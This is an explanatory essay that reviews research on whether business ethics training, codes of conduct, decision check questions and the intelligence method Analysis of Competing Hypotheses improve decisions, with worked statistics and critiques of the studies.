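*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined evaluations of 25 programs with 6,791 participants. Some evaluations measured several outcomes, so there were 38 results. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, a little above the conventional threshold of 0.20 for a small effect. Adding only about 17 unpublished results showing no effect would lower the average to that threshold (38 × (0.29 − 0.20) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 17).

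Results varied widely around the average, and chance variation between samples explained only 12% of the spread. Most of it must therefore come from differences in the programs, the participants or how researchers measured success.

| What researchers measured | Results | Participants | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 10 | 1,056 | 0.76 |
| Perceptions of other people's ethics | 5 | 985 | 0.37 |
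| Judgments of whether an act is ethical | 9 | 2,503 | 0.24 |
| Awareness of ethical issues | 2 | 202 | 0.24 |
| Perceptions of one's own ethics | 8 | 1,247 | 0.17 |
| Ethical behavior | 2 | 251 | −0.86 |

Moral reasoning accounts for much of the overall benefit. Without it, the average of the other rows, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.2.

The seemingly alarming figure for behavior comes from only two results. Waples and colleagues used "ethical behavior" for tests in which participants select the action they would take, not for what people did at work. The employee asked to book the December sale might choose "refuse and tell the auditor" on such a test and still book the sale when her bonus is at stake. Even a large positive figure would therefore have been weak evidence that training changes conduct.

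### Tests that resemble the course

The most common test of moral reasoning in these evaluations was Rest's Defining Issues Test, in which people read moral dilemmas and choose which considerations matter most. They score higher if they favor general principles over self-interest or social convention. Seven results from this test averaged 0.63. But students in a course based on Kohlberg's theory are taught that appeals to principle are more advanced reasoning, and they then score higher on the test for choosing such appeals. So they can learn which considerations to rank first without becoming more likely to act on them.

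The same problem affects tests of stepwise models. A course might teach students to identify everyone affected by a decision, then give an exam that awards a mark for each affected person they name. After the course, a student could score higher by naming the investors, the auditor and next quarter's sales team, but still decide to book the December sale, just as she would have before. Randomly assigning students to the course wouldn't solve this, because the control group would not have learned what the exam rewards.

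The largest effect for any specific test, 1.54, came from the Real Estate Ethics Survey, which originated in a dissertation on compulsory ethics education for real estate practitioners. We would expect an effect this large from a test written with a particular kind of training in mind. However, there were only two results from this survey, with 167 participants in total, and the training may simply have been good.

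Waples and colleagues advise evaluators to match the test to the course, since a poorly matched test may miss real learning. This is sensible for finding out whether students learned the material, but a closely matched test may give false confidence to a company that wants less fraud. The company could instead check expense claims or customer complaints a year later, because a course can't coach people for these as it can for a test.

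Measured effects may also depend on who does the testing. Gulseren and Turner report that two meta-analyses of science ethics courses found larger effects when the instructor was also the evaluator. Such instructors may know best what to measure, or they may write tests that suit their own teaching. In the business evaluations, the average effect was only slightly larger when the researcher had taught the program (0.45) than when someone else had (0.35).

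### Later reviews

A 2017 meta-analysis of business ethics programs by Medeiros and colleagues covered 83 results, including the 38 from the earlier analysis. According to Gulseren and Turner's summary, the benefit was large for ethical decision-making, moderate for ethical behavior and minimal for all other outcomes, including moral reasoning. This nearly reverses the earlier ranking, in which moral reasoning came first and behavior last. Either the newer studies found much smaller gains in moral reasoning, or the two teams sorted similar tests into different categories. In either case, a company would be unwise to choose a course because meta-analyses found that it improves one outcome more than another.

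Outcome labels can also mislead. Medeiros and colleagues divided outcomes into "behavioral" and "attitudinal" and found moderate benefits for the behavioral ones. But these included moral reasoning and decision-making as well as behavior, so an executive could easily conclude that training changes conduct when much of the evidence came from written tests.

Courses for scientists seem to produce larger benefits. Watts, Medeiros and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?*, combined 66 studies with 10,069 participants. According to Gulseren and Turner, knowledge was among the outcomes that improved most, while moral reasoning, awareness and decision-making improved moderately. Research ethics includes many definite rules, such as those on consent and data handling, which are easy to test. The advantage over business courses may therefore come partly from what researchers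 measured, though better teaching could also contribute.

*How Do We Know What Works?*, a critique by Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, also starts from the difficulty that meta-analyses have found positive effects on average but the programs vary considerably. Until evaluators use comparable outcomes, it will be hard to tell how much of that variation comes from the teaching.

### Which teaching methods look best

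Active methods generally did better than lectures. Waples and colleagues found an average effect of 0.54 for programs built around cases, compared with 0.39 for traditional classroom teaching. Programs with at least four kinds of learning activity had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.23 for those with fewer. Medeiros and colleagues also found large effects for programs that used several cases and debates. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason better when others challenge them. But debates also give students more practice at defending a position, which could help them rationalize.

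Workshops seemed much more effective than academic courses, at 1.66 compared with 0.29. The figure was also 1.66 for programs meant for professional development and for programs that concentrated practice into one period. All three figures are almost certainly based on the same three results, because each rests on three results with 287 participants and the published statistics match in every column. The analysis therefore can't separate the effects of the workshops' setting, purpose and schedule.

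Programs lasting less than a month did better than those of five months or more, averaging 1.04 compared with 0.31. Short programs may hold people's attention better, but their participants may also take the test while the material is fresh. Ten results from a mix of study designs, including some that followed people over longer periods, averaged 0.03. This is consistent with benefits fading, but the designs are too mixed to establish it.

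Voluntary programs averaged 0.57 and mandatory ones 0.28. People who sign up for ethics training are probably more interested in it, and perhaps more willing to change. A company that makes a successful voluntary course mandatory will probably get weaker results, particularly among the employees it is most worried about.

### A change to the investment adviser exam

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, studied misconduct at work, which avoids the problem of using tests that resemble the course. Their subjects were investment advisers in the United States, many of whom qualify by passing the Series 66 exam. The exam has two sections, one on technical material and one on rules and ethics, including the duty to put the investor's interests ahead of the adviser's own. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, rules and ethics made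 up 80% of the exam until 2010, when their share fell to 50%.

The researchers took most of their misconduct data from BrokerCheck, a database run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which also administers the exam. Their sample covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives from 2007 to 2017, according to Compliance Today (2020), a trade magazine.

Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who had the same employer in the same location and year. For example, among advisers working for one firm in one place in 2014, they compared those who had passed the exam in 2009 with those who had passed in 2011. Comparing everyone who took the old exam with everyone who took the new one would have been misleading. If a bank with aggressive sales targets had hired heavily after 2010, its new advisers would have had worse records for reasons unrelated to the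 exam.

Advisers who had passed the older exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct than comparable colleagues who had passed the newer one. If 8 in every 1,000 advisers with the newer exam committed misconduct in a given year, the figure for those with the older exam would be 6. That is a substantial difference for a change to one exam, especially since both groups had studied at least some ethics. Misconduct at work is also much better evidence than a test score, because advisers had money to gain from it.

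### Could something else explain the difference?

The exam date was not randomly assigned. Advisers who took the older exam will usually have more experience than colleagues who took the newer one. Some of the worst advisers from the earlier group may also have lost their jobs by 2014, making the group look more honest than it was at the start. Comparing people within the same employer, place and year does not by itself remove either problem.

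The new exam may also have changed who took it or who passed. Someone who is good at calculations but careless about rules would have had a better chance of passing after 2010. Kowaleski and colleagues considered this kind of selection and concluded that it did not fully explain the result.

The newer exam gave advisers less reason to study ethics, but it also gave them more reason to study technical material. If technical knowledge led some of them to sell complicated products that clients later complained about, misconduct could have risen even without the cut in ethics. The comparison can therefore show the effect of replacing ethics with technical material, but not the effect of cutting ethics alone.

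Recorded misconduct can also differ from actual misconduct, since an adviser who knows the rules well may be better at staying just inside them or at breaking them without leaving evidence. This is less plausible as the whole explanation because advisers who had passed the exam with more ethics were more likely to leave firms experiencing scandals, and their departures also predicted future scandals. Those who left after a scandal broke may only have been protecting their careers. The earlier departures suggest that some advisers had noticed something wrong and did not want to be part of it, although they could still have been worried mainly about their reputations.

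In an announcement from MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, Sutherland says that ethics training can make advisers value their reputation more and can make misconduct more psychologically uncomfortable for them. Clients would welcome either effect, but an adviser who behaves well to protect her reputation may behave differently when she is sure nobody will find out.

### Rules, norms or reasoning?

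The exam result is encouraging for ethics training, but it offers little direct support for structured ethical frameworks. The exam tests knowledge of what advisers may and may not do. Nobody asked the advisers to work through a set of steps when a client's interests conflicted with their own, and the study has no data on how they reasoned.

Kowaleski and colleagues argue that the exam changed what advisers regard as acceptable conduct, as well as their knowledge of specific rules. This would help explain why it influenced their choice of employer. An adviser who spends hours studying her duties to clients might learn that the profession takes those duties seriously. That change in norms could alter her first reaction to a questionable sale, before she deliberates. On Haidt's account, this would be an effective way to change moral judgments.

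Clear rules also leave less room for rationalization. An adviser who knows that she may not borrow money from an ordinary client can't easily persuade herself that a loan is fine because the client is rich and she will repay it soon. If she has only learned to balance the client's interests against her own, she can count both facts in favor of the loan. Similarly, the rule "Revenue counts when the contract is signed" would give the employee with the December sale a firmer reason to refuse than a list of people affected, which includes colleagues whose jobs may depend on the quarter's results.

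Waples and colleagues made nearly the opposite recommendation. They thought codes and guidelines were valuable but often insufficient, and urged instructors to teach strategies for working through ethical problems. Programs that covered such strategies averaged 0.55, compared with 0.35 for those that covered ethical standards. But a program that covered both could count toward both averages, so they don't directly compare teaching reasoning with teaching rules. The team compared each type of content with the same five results from programs that covered neither, which averaged −0.14. The outcomes were mostly written tests on which people trained in reasoning strategies would be expected to do well.

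The two bodies of evidence could mean either that strategies improve performance on ethics tests while rules and norms reduce misconduct, or that both kinds of teaching improve conduct. The adviser study doesn't settle which, because nobody in it received training in reasoning alone. The regulators who design the exam could find out by randomly assigning candidates extra questions on either specific rules or working through unfamiliar conflicts, telling them in advance what to study, and comparing their records five years later. Misconduct that no specific rule covers would be especially informative, because reasoning should have an advantage there.

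Training people to think about their own ethics can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (2019) reports an exercise meant to discourage scientists from shortcuts such as reporting only the analyses that worked. The exercise did not have that effect, and the results leaned toward participants rationalizing the practices instead. The paper also cites earlier research in which ethics training left some trainees overconfident about their integrity and their ability to handle ethical problems. One unsuccessful exercise is not enough to show that training generally encourages rationalization, but a course that leaves an employee surer of her integrity may make her slower to question the December sale.

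## Codes of ethics and check questions at the moment of decision

Companies also try to influence decisions as employees make them, so that employees don't have to rely on what they remember from an ethics course. A code of conduct may include check questions for employees who are unsure what to do, and professional associations publish codes that members can consult when a problem comes up. Both are inexpensive, and researchers can test them by showing them to a random half of a group.

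### What check questions are meant to do

The German research funder DFG gives two examples of check questions in a project description. In the "mirror test", employees ask themselves whether they could still look at themselves in the mirror, and in the "publicity test", they imagine the decision becoming public. Renerte, Baader and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Ethics in Action*, collected 727 questions from the world's largest companies and found that at least 35% of the Fortune Global 200 and 59% of the S&P 200 use check questions.

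An employee whose manager wants her to book a January sale in December may be so busy closing the quarter that she treats the request as routine. A check question could make her notice the ethical issue. It could also get her to consider people other than her manager, such as colleagues who would have to defend the accounts later. If she imagines explaining the sale to a journalist, she may realize she would be embarrassed. The theory behind the questions is that people have moral standards but don't always apply them, so a reminder may be enough. A reminder helps only if she has such standards and wants to apply them.

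Renerte and colleagues sorted the questions into five categories: law and reputation, company policies and culture, universal principles, the employee's own values, and peers. Companies favored questions about legal and company norms, while employees in a survey rated questions about universal principles and personal values as more useful. But employees can find a question useful without it changing what they do, so the survey doesn't show which kind a company should choose.

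### Reading a question

Much the same research team tested the questions in two experiments, reported in *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids in Organizations* (Baader, Egorov and colleagues, 2025). They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans in advance. They used short descriptions of a dilemma and offered money to make the choices more realistic.

In the first experiment, with 1,986 participants, reading a check question had no detectable effect on decisions, whether the question concerned the participants themselves, their peers or the company. *Promoting Integrity through Simple but Smart Questions*, an earlier conference summary by Witt, a member of the team, reported that a few questions seemed to help. Each participant had received either no question or one of 15, and with that many questions, one or two could easily look helpful by chance.

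### Software developers and the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, describes its code of ethics as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making." In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to see whether it does.

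Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Participants then read 11 vignettes and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most vignettes came from questions developers had posted online about topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers.

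The code made no statistically significant difference to responses to any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. Two vignettes resembled real scandals. In one, a developer could write software that evades a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their pollution only when they detected an inspection. In the other, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive, as in the dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car code. The table shows how many participants said they would do so in each case.

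| Action | Students with code | Students without | Professionals with code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write test-evading software | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Take data home | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |

A code can't improve decisions much if nearly everyone already makes the better choice, a problem called a ceiling effect. That happened in the vignette about taking data home, which only one of the 63 students would have done. A ceiling effect can't explain the result for the test-evading software, since 40% of the professionals were willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues had also picked vignettes that divided people in a pilot study.

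The small sample is a more serious limitation. For professionals' answers about the test-evading software, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the code's effect that runs from a 13-percentage-point decrease to a 24-point increase. On a vignette that splits people evenly, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 27 points among professionals or 35 among students. The researchers' correction for running many tests raises those figures. The study would probably have missed an effect as large as the Swiss resuscitation checklist's, about 13 points. Combining each person's 11 answers into one score would have made the test more sensitive, but the researchers would have had to decide which answer was the ethical one each time.

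The comparison group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics. The study therefore tested whether the code adds anything to a general reminder, and a group with no reminder might have answered differently. It is also unclear how carefully the professionals read the code, because the researchers didn't track, for privacy reasons, whether they opened the web page with the full text. The researchers did track this for students, and excluding the two who had barely looked at the page didn't change the result.

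Earlier research is more favorable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions that found fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. One of the two, by Cleek and Leonard, tested business students and was the model for the ACM experiment. So the ACM result is a reason to doubt that a brief look at a code has much effect, but it is weak evidence against codes in general.

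### Knowing about a scandal

After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognized any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw the connection between their own work and infamous cases.

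This is plausible, because a scandal shows what can follow from a decision that seems purely technical. But knowledge of the Volkswagen scandal was not randomly assigned. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and a student who had just agreed to write the software might not have wanted to mention the scandal. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, although it had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion. Many of the others had presumably heard of it, so whether people mention it probably depends on whether they make the connection or bother to answer, as well as on whether they know the story. A much better test would be to show a random half of participants a news report about the scandal before they decide.

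### Short and long anti-bribery policies

One explanation for these results is that people don't absorb what they read, especially when it is long. Koebis, Oded and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Less More?* by randomly assigning 1,235 employees of an international technology company to receive a 19-page anti-bribery policy in legal language, a two-page version, a one-page illustrated summary or no policy. The employees then answered questions about the rules and about what they thought was normal in the company, and played a bribery game with money at stake.

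None of the three policies improved knowledge of the rules or reduced corrupt behavior in the game, and the short versions did no better than the long one. This evidence is stronger than the ACM study's because the sample was much larger. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 309 people, which is usually enough to detect a difference of 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no measure. The game also gave employees a reason to behave badly, unlike a question about what they would do.

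However, the experiment can't show whether learning the rules makes employees less corrupt, because reading the policies didn't teach them the rules. They may have skimmed the text, or already known most of it. The investment advisers whose exam covered more ethics had to study the rules to qualify, and they later had lower rates of misconduct. Both findings could be right if rules change conduct only after people have learned them.

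Koebis and colleagues did find robust evidence that employees base their behavior on what they consider the norm. A company might therefore achieve more by changing what employees see their managers do than by rewriting its policy. But the researchers assigned policies at random, not beliefs about norms. An employee who wants the money has a motive to believe that everyone takes bribes, just as Dana told herself that everybody keeps extra change, so part of the link between perceived norms and behavior may be rationalization.

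### Having to answer

Baader and colleagues required the 1,322 participants in their second experiment to answer the check questions, since just reading a question takes almost no effort. According to Witt's description of the plan, participants first made decisions without any questions, then two weeks later answered the check questions and made a final decision.

Answering had no overall effect either, but the results depended on participants' moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to their view of themselves. Psychologists commonly measure it by listing traits such as honesty and kindness and asking people how much it matters to them to have these traits. A low score doesn't mean that someone always behaves badly. Aquino (2009) observes that people abandon their moral principles in one situation and act on them with great determination in another.

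Answering the questions led to marginally more ethical decisions among participants with high moral identity, but significantly fewer among those with low moral identity. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average. If answering raised the share of ethical decisions by five points in one half of a workforce and lowered it by five in the other, an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the questions were harmless.

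### How an answer can become a license

Baader and colleagues think the split fits motivated moral reasoning, in which people reason toward the moral conclusion they want. Suppose the employee with the December sale wants her bonus and doesn't much mind what the sale implies about her character. She can ignore a check question if she only reads it, but if she has to answer, she looks for an answer that would let her go ahead. Most check questions make this easy because they call for a prediction or an opinion that nobody will verify. Once she has written her answer, she has passed a test that her company set, so she now has a reason to think the sale is acceptable, though she may have felt uneasy about it before.

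The table gives an example of each of the five kinds of question, with an answer that would suit her.

| Category | Question | Convenient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Law and reputation | "Will the reputation of our company be damaged if my decision is made public?" | No, the sale is real and only a few weeks early. |
| Company policies and culture | Does this fit our values? | Yes, we are proud of meeting our targets. |
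| Universal principles | Is this fair to everyone affected? | Yes, the customer will sign anyway, so nobody loses. |
| Own values | Could I look at myself in the mirror? | Yes, I am protecting my team's jobs. |
| Peers | What would my colleagues think? | They did the same last year. |

An employee with high moral identity also wants the bonus, but she wants to think of herself as honest, and an obviously weak excuse would threaten that. When she tries to write that the sale is only a few weeks early, she may notice that she wouldn't accept this excuse from anyone else. The same question can therefore lead her to refuse.

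This account fits the evidence from Uhlmann and colleagues that people choose principles selectively, and from Valdesolo and DeSteno that people use thinking time to excuse themselves. Having to answer a question gives people that time and a reason to construct an excuse.

If the account is right, the wording of the question matters a great deal. "Has the customer signed the contract?" leaves as little room for excuses as a clear rule does, because an auditor can check the answer. A company could also use Koriat's method and ask for the strongest reason against the decision, then send the answer to someone outside the sales team. These changes might still fail, because an employee can write down a weak objection and dismiss it.

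### Other explanations for the split

The same pattern could arise without any biased reasoning. People sometimes feel that a good deed entitles them to a lapse, which psychologists call moral licensing. A participant might have answered a check question honestly, felt virtuous for considering it, and then chosen the money. Others may have resented being lectured, particularly if they didn't care much about morality. *Mis-Nudging Morality* cites research in which moral reminders reduced self-serving behavior, but also several interventions that backfired.

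Participants' answers could help distinguish these explanations. If the cause is motivated reasoning, participants with low moral identity should give answers that excuse the choice they then make. If it is moral licensing or resentment, they could admit that the choice would look terrible on a front page and still make it.

Because participants in the two-week design had already made a decision before they saw any questions, they may also have used their answers to defend it. But this would mostly keep decisions as they were. It could produce fewer ethical decisions only if participants who were not given questions tended to become more ethical the second time.

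The split could also be due to chance. Researchers who find no overall effect can usually divide their participants in many ways, for example by age, income or personality. If they check ten unrelated traits for an effect that doesn't exist, using the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Preregistration protects against this only if the plan named moral identity. Moral identity is at least an obvious trait to examine, since the questions are supposed to work by reminding people of their moral standards. Still, the improvement among people with high moral identity was only marginal, and a single experiment can't establish that check questions make some people worse. A new experiment with the split as its main test would be much more convincing.

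The two experiments also differed in design, since only the second was planned with an earlier round of decisions and a two-week gap. To find out whether answering made the difference, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read or answer the same questions in a single experiment.

If the backfire is real, the questions do harm among the employees companies most need to influence. A company can't easily give the questions only to people with high moral identity, because anyone who knows the purpose of the screening can claim that honesty matters a great deal to them.

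### Stating a standard before the temptation

Asking people about their moral views doesn't always backfire. In a laboratory experiment by the economist Michael Kurschilgen, stating their views behind a veil of ignorance made people's choices less selfish, according to UniDistance Suisse's project summary, *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*. Timing may matter, since the employee with the December sale already knows what her answer will cost. Companies could try having sales staff write down when revenue should count before they learn their quarterly targets.

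The exercise also polarized participants' choices, because they reflected on different ideals of fairness, such as equality and efficiency. Learning how their peers behaved did not reduce the gap. After this exercise, two managers dividing a bonus pool might each favor themselves less, yet one might pay everyone the same while the other gave most of the money to the best performers.

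## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in intelligence work

Researchers can check whether a structured method makes intelligence analysts more accurate, because analysts deal more often with questions of fact, such as who carried out an attack or what a factory makes. An ethical question such as whether a manager should divide a bonus pool equally or by performance has no established correct answer to check against.

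In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), analysts score each piece of evidence against every possible explanation. ACH is not an ethical framework, but like many of them it has a list of considerations, a score for each, a rule for combining the scores and a written record of the result. It is also meant to stop people from simply confirming what they already believe.

### How ACH became standard practice

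Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, presented ACH in a 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. He thought analysts tend to settle on one explanation early and then look for support. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial questions because the completed matrix leaves an audit trail.

Such methods spread after two intelligence failures, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law required US agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. A 2009 US government manual and a 2013 UK Ministry of Defence handbook both include ACH. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) notes that US agencies had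 long known the drawbacks of relying on expert judgment and intuition. Those drawbacks were a good reason to look for a better method, but they weren't evidence that ACH was better. ACH has remained popular, and *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* (Skiadas, 2025) lists it among commonly used techniques.

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran an early experiment on ACH whose modest result has sometimes been overstated. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Folker found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, describe the same results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

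### The eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, set out the procedure as analysts learn it:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can both be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them, including anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Mark each item as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable for each hypothesis.
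4. Remove items that don't help to distinguish between the hypotheses, and reconsider the hypotheses themselves.
5. Add up the inconsistent marks. The hypothesis with the fewest is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and why you rejected the alternatives.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

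In step 5, analysts ignore all the evidence that fits a hypothesis, because Heuer thought people are too easily impressed by such evidence, which often fits the alternatives just as well. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence analysts mostly ask about particular events, and a single report seldom rules out an explanation completely.

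### How counting can give the wrong answer

Suppose analysts must judge whether a new plant makes fertilizer or chemical weapons, and they initially consider both equally likely. The table gives the probability of seeing each item of evidence at each kind of plant.

| Evidence | If it makes fertilizer | If it makes weapons | Inconsistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed guards | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fertilizer |
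| Deliveries at night | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fertilizer |
| No company name on the gate | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fertilizer |
| Regular sales to local farmers | 0.9 | 0.01 | Weapons |

Fertilizer has three inconsistent marks and weapons has one, so ACH favors weapons.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a very different answer. It multiplies the starting odds by a ratio for each item: the probability of seeing it if the plant makes fertilizer, divided by the probability if it makes weapons. If the items are independent of one another at each kind of plant, the odds in favor of fertilizer are:

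(0.4 ÷ 0.6)³ × (0.9 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.296 × 90 ≈ 26.7 to 1

That is a probability of about 96%. The count goes wrong because it weights armed guards, which are only slightly more common at weapons plants, the same as sales to farmers, which weapons plants almost never make.

ACH also has no step for considering how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in. If the analysts knew that the country had 27 weapons plants for every fertilizer plant, the same evidence would leave the two explanations about equally likely.

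Some versions of ACH use weights. In the one Dhami and colleagues describe, an inconsistent item scores 1 point and a highly inconsistent item scores 2. Weapons now has 2 points and fertilizer 3, so the answer is still wrong. Rating the sales records as highly credible adds 0.8 to the weapons score, but the total of 2.8 is still lower than fertilizer's 3. If the analyst also rates the other three items as having low credibility, each scores 0.7, and fertilizer wins with a total of 2.1. But armed guards are weak evidence of what the plant makes, even if she is certain they are there.

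Software based on ACH also has analysts rate how relevant each item is. In the version that *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reproduced for an experiment, one item could score up to 4 points against a hypothesis. An analyst could use these weights to get the right answer here, but she would have to realize that the sales matter far more than the guards, which is much of what she needs the method to help her with.

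Step 4 can also change the result. If the analyst deletes one of the three weaker items, weapons still wins by two marks to one. If she deletes two, the hypotheses tie, and if she deletes all three, fertilizer wins. The instructions include no rule for how weak an item must be before she removes it. An analyst who already suspects a weapons program can therefore keep all three and sincerely believe she has followed the procedure. The committee had similar freedom when it could choose its weights after scoring the home medical test.

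Even analysts with no preferred hypothesis can read the evidence the same way and rank the hypotheses differently. Suppose five items are mildly inconsistent with one hypothesis, giving it a score of 5, and three items are somewhat more inconsistent with another. The second hypothesis scores 3 if an analyst gives each of those three items a single mark and 6 if she gives each a double mark, so the ranking depends on how readily she gives double marks.

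### Sixty clues about an explosion

Cheikes and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, and published the experiment again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. They asked 24 employees of a large research and development company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what had caused the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, that friction had produced a spark, or that a gun captain had planted a device.

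Nobody has conclusively established the cause, so the researchers could not score the answers for accuracy. They gave participants 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, asked how confident they were in each explanation. If people who favored an explanation rated the next batch as more supportive of it, they were probably bending the evidence to fit their belief. The researchers randomly assigned 12 participants to learn and use ACH.

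Among participants without analysis experience, the correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. This is the best result for ACH in these experiments and suggests that the method may help beginners, but it compares only five people with seven. The statistical test also treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Among the experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

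ACH also changed how people misread evidence. Participants without ACH rated items as evidence for or against explanations to which the researchers considered them irrelevant 78 times, and 61 of those ratings were supportive. ACH users made 101 such ratings, of which 53 were supportive, so their mistakes were more balanced but no less common.

The method did not detectably make people more willing to give up their first theory. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that, in their judgment, friction was the best-supported explanation by the end. On average, both groups still had the most confidence in the ramming theory.

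### Fifty analysts and a captured stranger

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on a task with an answer key. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use ACH, after half a day of training, or to work however they liked. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience.

The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a man captured at random in a fictional region most likely belonged to. The Acanda were 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts knew 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each attribute was in every tribe. If the attributes are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

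If the four tribes were equally common, the same calculation would make Acanda the best guess, at about 36%. But because so few people are Acanda, it is the least likely answer.

| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key items | 60% | 4% |
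| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so neither group did well. For choosing the right tribe, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for ACH's effect from a 24-percentage-point decrease to a 29-point increase, which is too wide to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm.

The drop in the use of population shares is more convincing, because the difference is large and ACH does not prompt analysts to use them. A method can make people overlook information it leaves out, even when it is on the page in front of them.

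ACH would have worked poorly on this task even if analysts had applied it perfectly. Suppose an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half its members would match the man. Conda, Bango and Acanda then tie with five marks each, while Dengo, the second most likely tribe, ranks last with seven. Giving double marks wherever only 10% of a tribe would match adds two points to every total, so the ranking stays the same. In practice, 80% of ACH users ended with at least two tribes tied, compared with 19% of the untrained analysts whose rankings the researchers could assess.

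Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the counting rule and relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 combined evidence for and against each tribe. The experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, and an agency that pays for the training can expect similar use. The control group also used part of the method unprompted, with 16 of its 25 members drawing a matrix.

The last row of the table matters most for rationalization. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match the judgments in their own matrix. In the control group, all 16 analysts whose work allowed the comparison were consistent. The mismatches might have been arithmetic errors, or analysts might have distrusted the totals and relied on their own impressions. Either way, a supervisor who read the matrix as the reason for the conclusion would have been mistaken.

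Afterward, the analysts estimated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The four estimates should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The typical estimate was off by about 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. The analysts who had not used ACH did better on both measures, but both differences could be due to chance.

ACH helped analysts judge which facts were informative. The researchers compared the analysts' ratings of each fact's usefulness with how much that fact improved the chance of a correct answer. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. But ACH users who judged usefulness well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who judged it badly. The analysts using ACH seem to have learned which facts mattered but had no good way to combine them.

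### Less tidy evidence

Real analysts rarely know that exactly 75% of a tribe speaks a certain language. In the experiment by Karvetski and Mandel, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each file contained a background check verdict, such as "likely," and statements from two informants. One informant might be rated completely reliable and another as someone whose reliability "cannot be judged."

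The researchers asked participants what probability they attached to each of these phrases, then checked whether their later judgments were consistent with those probabilities. Someone whose own judgments conflict must be wrong about at least one of them, though this test can't show who was right about a suspect. Participants who used ACH were no more consistent than the others by any of the main measures. Both groups gave "gang member" and "street artist" probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

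The six cases included mirror-image pairs, in which the claims about gang members and street artists were swapped. A consistent person should swap the two probabilities as well. ACH users were off by an average of 22 percentage points and the others by 18, a small difference that was just short of statistical significance.

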